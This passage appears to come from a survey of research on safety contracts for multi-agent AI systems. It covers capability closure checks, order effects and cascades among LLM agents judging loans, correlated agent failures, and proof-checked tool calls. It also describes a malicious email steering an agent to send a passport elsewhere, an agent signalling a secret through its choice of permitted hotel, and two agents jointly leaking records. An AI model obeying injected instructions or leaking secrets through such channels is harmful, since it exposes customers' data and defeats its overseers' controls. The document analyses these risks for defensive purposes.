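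When Spera compared planners on the tasks, a baseline that follows a workflow started steps before all their preconditions were present in 38.2% of the cases with such rules. The hypergraph planner never did, which follows from its definition. The 38.2% comes from a subset of 280 ToolBench trajectories, but a rate of 47.4% implies that only about 237 have such rules, so it is unclear which cases Spera counted.

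These figures suggest that agents often need several capabilities at once for ordinary work. They don't measure how often a combination is dangerous, because none of the results involves a forbidden capability or a real incident. A provisional patent covers the method, and Spera has a commercial interest in it as an employee of Minerva CQ, which makes AI for customer service.

### Keeping the assumptions up to date

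Stating the assumptions solves the problem for two fixed agents, but companies keep adding agents and tools. A single closure calculation on a group's joint capabilities shows whether the group can reach anything forbidden. With 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules of up to four preconditions each, the calculation takes on the order of 21,000 steps, so a company could repeat it whenever an agent joins or gets a new tool.

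Keeping the list of rules complete is much harder. Suppose someone adds a calendar tool that can send outsiders invitations containing customer records. Every agent that reads records then needs a new assumption, but if nobody notices the problem, the calculation still classifies the group as safe. When another company supplies one of the agents, the developers of the other agents may not even know what it can do.

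A broad assumption also rules out useful work. If the agent that reads records may never work with one that sends emails, they can't email customers their own invoices. The hypergraph can't express a finer distinction, because it treats every capability in the group as available to all its members. A more permissive contract would let the agents cooperate as long as the first never passes on confidential records. But "confidential records don't influence the messages" is a hyperproperty, so McCullough's problem arises again.

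### Groups of language models

In the position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (May 2026) argue from experiments that testing models separately does little to predict how they will behave as a group. They use "interaction topology" to mean which agents see each other's messages, in what order they act and how the system combines their answers.

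The experiment used 5,760 artificial loan applications. Four copies of one language model played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. In the sequential design, each agent read the application and all earlier answers, and the last one decided. In the parallel design, the four answered separately and a fifth copy acted as judge. The role descriptions stayed the same throughout.

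Bajaj and colleagues report three kinds of failure. The first is that changing only the order of the agents changed how many applications the group approved:

| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

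Another failure is the information cascade, in which later agents adopt an early judgement even when it is wrong. Agents using the small model agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors, while those using the large models agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. Some of this agreement may arise without a cascade, because copies of one model often reach the same answer independently.

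The remaining failure, functional collapse, appeared in the parallel design. The small model approved 98.3% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. Approval rates were nearly equal across ethnic groups, as demographic parity requires, but only because the system refused almost no one. The large Llama model still distinguished between applicants, approving 75% of those with low scores and 90% of those with high scores.

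Bajaj and colleagues write that order matters more as models grow, but the data contradict this. The gap between the lowest and highest approval rates shrank from 59 points to about 22 as models grew. Functional collapse occurred only in the small model, so scale matters too. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

These agents had no formal guarantee for the experiments to refute, since nobody had proved that the model follows the role description in its prompt. But the results do matter for contracts that rest on tests. An agent tested alone saw only applications, while in a group it also sees other agents' opinions. The old test result may not apply to these new inputs, just as a test of a camera may not apply after an update to the controller changes its pictures.

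The requirement that order should not affect the decision is a hyperproperty, because testing it means comparing runs of the same application with the agents in different orders. Four agents have 24 possible orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million. Letting agents answer without seeing each other's messages removes the dependence on order by design, although the small model's collapse shows that this can create another problem.

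### Contracts for AI agents

Several papers from 2026 propose contracts for AI agents. *Agent Contracts* (2026) adds limits on resources and time, including rules for agents that delegate work to others, but leaves formal verification to future work.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) provides both proofs and measurements. Its contracts contain starting conditions, strict rules, rules that an agent may briefly break, and ways to recover. Two agents can be connected only if the output of one meets the starting conditions of the other, and neither agent is permitted an action that the other's contract prohibits. This second requirement compares single actions, so it wouldn't detect a prohibited combination of actions that are each permitted.

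An earlier version of the framework multiplied the agents' reliabilities, which assumes that the agents fail independently. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested that assumption on 18,000 retail and financial tasks, in which one agent handed its work to another and a program scored the results. In the 6,000 tasks where both agents were copies of the same model, one failed 39.4% of the time and the other 37.2%. If they had failed independently, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. Among the tasks where at least one failed, both failed 90% of the time.

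The tendency of two agents to fail together matters most when one is supposed to catch the other's mistakes. Using a different model for one agent reduced this tendency, but choosing that model from a different company did not consistently reduce it further. In a handoff, an error by the first agent can cause the second to fail, but agents also tended to fail together when they worked without seeing each other's output.

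The researchers therefore calculate a lower bound that doesn't assume independence. Suppose three agents each succeed on 60% of tasks, and each pair succeeds together on 46.5%. The union bound gives a lower bound of zero for all three succeeding together, because their failure rates add up to 120%. The pairwise rates give a higher one. The tasks where the first and second agents both succeed, and those where the first and third both succeed, all lie within the 60% where the first succeeds. These two sets must overlap, so all three agents succeed on at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33% of tasks.

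For four real agents, measurements of pairs gave a lower bound of 24.6% on how often all four succeed, and adding measurements of triples raised it to 41.2%. The observed rate was 53.3%. These bounds hold with 95% confidence, but only for the kinds of task, model versions and connections between agents used in the measurements, so replacing a model requires new ones. The number of cases also doubles with each added agent, so the method can't handle a chain of 50.

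*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) instead blocks actions that could break a contract. An agent must attach a proof to every tool call, and a program called the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct. In the paper's example, an agent arranges a trip with a budget of €2,000 and may send the customer's passport only to the consulate. If a malicious email leads the agent to try sending the passport elsewhere, the agent can't prove that this respects the contract, so the Airlock doesn't run the call.

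Each proof must show that the tool's model allows at least one state and that every state it allows would satisfy the contract. Without the first condition, a call the model doesn't cover would pass vacuously. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract then holds at every moment, even if the agent is malicious. They assume that the proof checker is sound, that the models include everything the tools can do, and that the agent can act only through the Airlock. They formalised the framework in Lean but don't report how often agents find the proofs they need.

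They also state when separately verified tools can work together. While one tool runs, any change in another tool's area must be one that the other tool's proof allows while that tool is idle. Keeping the tools' data separate isn't enough. For example, a shop may charge an earlier payment while the agent is booking a hotel. The payment tool's proof remains valid during the booking if it allows such charges. Otherwise, someone has to revise the proof.

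Contracts of this kind constrain each run separately, so they can't fully prevent leaks. An agent that has read a secret could signal it by choosing one of two permitted hotels. In the travel example, the agent therefore never sees the passport's contents and can only ask a tool to send the document.

The framework so far covers one agent under one contract. Suppose two companies' agents work under separate contracts. One contract lets its agent share customer records with the partner's agent, and the other lets the partner's agent email anyone. Each call could satisfy its own contract, and the records could still reach outsiders. To prevent this, the companies would need a contract that covers both agents.
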